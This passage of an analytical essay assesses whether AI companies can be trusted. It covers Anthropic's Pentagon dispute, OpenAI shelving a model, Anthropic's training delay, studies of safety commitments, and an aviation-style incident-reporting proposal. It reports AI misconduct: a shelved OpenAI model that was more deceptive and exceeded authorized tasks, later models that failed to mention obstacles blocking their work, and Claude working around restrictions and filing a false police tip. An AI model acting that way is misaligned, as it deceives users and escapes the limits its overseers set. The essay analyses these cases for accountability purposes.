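In September a federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view in a separate case about a different rule. Two of the three judges who heard the case held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, Nolan reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is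 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Both reactions to Anthropic make some sense, because a supplier that puts its principles above a customer's orders is more dependable for people who share those principles and less dependable for a customer who wants obedience.

### OpenAI shelves a model

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

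OpenAI gave up some sales and whatever it had spent preparing that version for release. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new flagship. A model that deceives its users and goes beyond its instructions is also a bad product, and businesses would have complained. An ordinary software company might have made the same decision about a buggy release.

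The timing makes OpenAI's motive harder to judge. Jacob Coxon's resignation had put AI safety on the front pages less than three weeks before the news came out, so a reputation for caution was worth more than usual. As in the invented example, this makes the decision weaker evidence of sincerity. OpenAI may well have been sincere, but it would have had reason to make the same decision even if it wasn't.

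Outsiders also can't test a model that was never released. OpenAI could make its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra more convincing by publishing the model's scores beside the minimum it set in advance. It did publish some mixed results for the successor in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests they were more likely to fail to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, that had blocked their work. OpenAI would have had little reason to report the second result if it only wanted credit for caution.

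### Anthropic waits six weeks

Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei announced the delay in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" and said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and would wait 14 days before using each new model for research on making AI more capable.

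Delaying a new model by six weeks may cost Anthropic more than the Pentagon contract did. Anthropic took in about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, or about $3.8 billion in six weeks. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay would cost around $380 million. The 10% is a guess, and Anthropic can use some of the idle computing power to serve customers or run smaller experiments, so the true figure may be much lower.

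As a way to slow down AI, the delay does very little. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Taking the middle of that range:

2.5 days × 24 ÷ 42 days = 1.4 hours gained for each day of waiting

Six weeks of security work could make this model considerably safer, but it might not change when anyone builds a dangerous one, because other companies are still training models and so is Anthropic, on a smaller scale. The delay is more convincing as evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue than as a way to reduce the danger Amodei describes.

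Investors who had just bought shares bear part of the cost of the delay, while Anthropic already had their money. Announcing the delay before the share sale would have been a stronger signal, because it might have lowered the price. The delay is also only a plan so far, though anyone can check in January whether Anthropic waited, if it says when training begins.

### Do the companies keep their promises?

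A company's record on its ordinary promises covers far more of what it does than the expensive decisions that make news. Two studies have examined these promises systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had done what they told the Biden administration they would do, such as having outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks.

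| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no questions | 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power |
| What earns points | The company's own published evidence that it acted | A commitment in the framework |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |
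| Typical score | Average 53% | Median 18% |

Neither study quite measures whether companies keep their promises. Wang and colleagues gave no point when they found no published evidence, although a company may have done the work in private. They counted only documents available by the end of 2024, so Apple, which signed that July, had five months to publish evidence, while OpenAI had almost a year and a half. OpenAI documented what it did best, scoring 25 points out of 30, but another company may have kept its promises more faithfully.

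Companies scored lowest on the protection of model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17%, or about 8 of 48 points, and 11 companies scored zero. Some silence is sensible because details could help a thief, but a company can say it has a program to detect disloyal insiders without explaining how the program works.

Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down. Their standard was demanding because it came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that adopted the best practices already found across the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, three times the median. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break. Some commitments were weaker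 in later versions, and unless a company explains the change, readers can't tell whether it learned something or just lowered its standards.

California now fines large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. Anthropic earned that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. The law could even encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks with fewer promises, because those are harder to violate.

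Newer evidence isn't reassuring. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of how much AI companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though changes in the questions and the list of companies may explain part of the drop. In February 2026, in the same week as Hegseth's ultimatum, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Nobody had forced Anthropic to drop the pledge, and it did so within days of taking a great risk to keep a different promise. Anthropic argued that stopping alone wouldn't help if its competitors carried on, which may be true but was just as true when it made the pledge in 2023.

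Specific promises are the easiest to check. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a team that would work on controlling superintelligence. Fortune reported ten months later that the team, by then disbanded, had never received it. Google had promised the White House that it would publish safety reports with its significant new models, then released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing its report. Google said the release was experimental, although the public could already use the model.

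### A false tip to the police

Companies also report their own failures. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic described the case on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had acted on real websites during tests and internal work. In most of them, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

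The police site had marked the tip as spam, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet without anyone finding out. Reporting the tip is therefore decent evidence of integrity. But the company was also about to publish its prospectus, so it had a legal reason to be thorough that month.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic presumably spent part of that time not noticing the tip and part not telling anyone about it. Slow detection would be a failure of ability, which is serious for a company that sells agents to run unsupervised, while slow reporting would be a failure of integrity. A timeline giving the dates of the tip, its discovery by an employee and Anthropic's call to the police would let outsiders judge each separately.

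People react differently to mistakes and deliberate wrongdoing. In a 2004 experiment, Peter Kim and colleagues showed people a job interview in which an accountant faced an accusation about an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial if the error came from ignorance, but a denial worked better if she had done it on purpose. People seem to forgive an admitted mistake but treat admitted dishonesty as a sign of bad character. A company therefore gains by describing a failure as a mistake. Anthropic did this by using the word "unintended", though there is no sign that the word was inaccurate.

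California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026, normally within 15 days. The definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a false tip that ended up in a spam folder probably doesn't qualify. The public still depends on the company to disclose failures of this size.

### Whom do people trust instead?

Of the institutions in Anthropic's own survey, Americans trusted AI companies the least to make decisions about AI. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% chose making companies legally liable for harm and 44% chose putting safety ahead of growth. Liability gives people some protection even if a company is dishonest, so it appeals to those who don't trust the company.

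People usually trust universities more than companies to develop AI. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, 50% had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers to develop AI and 49% had that much confidence in the military. Slightly fewer had that much confidence in technology companies. A 2023 report by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG covered 17 countries. Between 76% and 82% of people had confidence in universities, research institutions and defense organizations to develop and govern AI in the public interest, while about a third lacked confidence in governments and businesses.

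These surveys can't show whether distrust of the companies has since spread to academics. To find out, pollsters would have to ask about both groups repeatedly and see whether confidence in academics fell after the companies' scandals. The closest evidence is a 2025 paper in *PNAS Nexus* by Dror Walter and colleagues, who compared American views of AI scientists with views of climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents rated AI scientists lowest, particularly on whether they take enough care to avoid unintended consequences. But "AI scientists" includes people at OpenAI and at universities, and respondents may have been thinking mainly of the companies.

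There is better evidence that company funding can reduce trust in research. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of each trial and its funder. When the summary named a drug company as the funder, the odds that doctors would prescribe the drug were about half as high as when it named the National Institutes of Health. Doctors know that drug companies have sometimes hidden bad results, so some suspicion was justified, but company funding lowered their trust in rigorous trials as well as sloppy ones.

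AI research could easily have the same problem, because few people in the field are completely independent of the companies. According to Stanford University's AI Index, industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among AI faculty with traceable funding at four leading universities, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. Even researchers who take no such money may need a company's permission to study an unreleased model.

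Some organizations try to show that they are independent of the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has accepted free access and computing credits from developers but says it takes no payment for its evaluations. A suspicious reader could still object that METR depends on access that a company can withdraw. Public funding for computing power and a legal right to test models would weaken that objection. Both would also help honest companies, since a good result from an independent laboratory would be more convincing than one in a company's own system card.

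### Should AI companies behave like airlines?

Airlines are an obvious comparison because passengers trust them with their lives and can't inspect the engines. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, argues that Anthropic should stop talking so much about safety. She cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that airline advertisements in the 1930s avoided showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance, which might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s, advertising its security while terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people, and the industry stopped using the word "safe" for good. In her view, Amodei's warnings reassure engineers and corporate buyers but make everyone else associate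 AI with danger.

Her account of the history supports a different lesson at least as well. In 1992 an American jury found Pan Am guilty of willful misconduct for the security failures that allowed the bombing. Pan Am had advertised security it wasn't providing, so passengers who believed the advertisements had misplaced their trust. An airline with the same security that advertised it less would have been just as dangerous.

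Airlines can also say nothing about danger because other people vouch for their safety. Regulators certify the planes, independent investigators publish the causes of crashes, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. If AI companies stopped talking about danger today, the public would know less and would have no inspectors or similar safety record to rely on instead. Silence would also calm people less than it does with airlines, because people who are afraid of flying can avoid it, but they could lose their jobs to AI even if they never use it.

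What airlines do out of passengers' sight is the more useful part of the comparison. In the fall of 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

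In response, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and near misses confidentially, and analysts remove the names and publish the reports in a database that anyone can search. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally doesn't penalize an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could take away their licenses. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled flight data so that analysts can find dangers no single airline would notice.

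In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. But the companies run the forum, and outsiders can't see most of what they exchange. A public database would have let every developer learn from Claude's false police tip and given academics material they now have to wait for companies to release.

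Copying the airlines wouldn't be simple. A near miss usually frightens at least one person in the cockpit, who can then report it. Claude's tip went unnoticed for weeks, so a reporting system for AI would depend on companies monitoring their agents much more closely. Pilots who report an honest mistake risk their licenses, but an AI company that files a report may reveal the weakness its competitors could best use to win customers.
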